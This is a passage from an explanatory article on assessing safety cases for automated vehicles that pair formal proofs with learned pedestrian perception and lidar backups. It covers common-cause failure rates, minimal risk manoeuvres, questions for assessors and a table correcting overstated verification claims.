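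Those measurements can make the whole safety case fail. Suppose the target is one collision in 100,000 approaches. If the learned channel and the lidar checker perform like the two channels in the earlier example, with 5% of failures having a common cause, both fail together about once in 20,000 encounters. That is five times the target even if everything else works perfectly. A better proof about the controller wouldn't lower this rate, so the engineers have to improve the channels, reduce the common causes, or restrict where and how fast the car drives.

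The lidar is the fallback for both missed pedestrians and distance errors, so a single lidar fault removes two protections. If engineers also use the same type of lidar to measure the reference distance in tests, a calibration error could affect both measurements and go undetected.

The safety case needs a separate calculation for how the car responds to leaving the ODD. EU rules call for a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows to a stop in the safest possible place. Except in severe failures, its braking should not exceed 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 24 metres to stop, compared with 16 metres at 6 m/s². The rules list fog among the conditions the system has to recognise, and the longer braking distance means it must do so early. The car must also still be able to brake harder for a pedestrian.

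### What an assessor should ask

Schwalbe recommends checking that each method of collecting evidence measures what the claim needs, is known to work and was applied correctly. For a system that combines proofs with learned perception, an assessor can put more specific questions:

1. Is the proved property about people and distances on the road, or about labels, pixels or simulated images?
2. Could every stated premise be true and the claim still be false? The assessor should try to construct such a case, like the pedestrian with the outstretched arm.
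3. How often does each assumption fail, and how many independent encounters support that figure?
4. Did the engineers use the test data to train the network, set a margin or choose between versions?
5. Can the car detect a failed assumption in time to respond, and does the response depend on the component that failed?
6. What could make the main channel and its backup fail together?
7. Does the proof apply to the software in the car, with its actual numerical precision and current network parameters?
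8. Do the published numbers agree with each other? The constants that Santa Cruz and colleagues published for their sign estimator didn't.
9. Which tests must the engineers repeat after a software update?

The wording of a guarantee can also be a warning sign. According to Schwalbe's slides, KI Absicherung, a German research project on pedestrian detection, aims to make the safety of AI-based functions "provable". But many of the methods in the slides are tests, training techniques and ways to interpret a network. These can support a safety case, but they don't prove how the system will behave on the street. "Provable" may be a translation of the German "nachweisbar", which can also mean "demonstrable". An assessor should ask which meaning the developers intend.

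Other claims drop the conditions that make them true:

| Overstated claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The network is formally verified" | Its answers don't change under specified small changes to specified images |
| "The margin covers 90% of pedestrians" | It covers 90% of labels on average, if new cases resemble the calibration data |
| "The checker detects every obstacle" | One step of the lidar algorithm detects obstacles that meet conditions on size, distance and signal strength |
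| "The software is certified, so it detects pedestrians reliably" | A certifier checked a process or component against a standard, which may not include a miss rate |
| "The box is guaranteed to contain the pedestrian" | The box contains the label, if the original box overlapped it sufficiently |

The last overstatement is especially easy to miss because engineers often call labels "ground truth".
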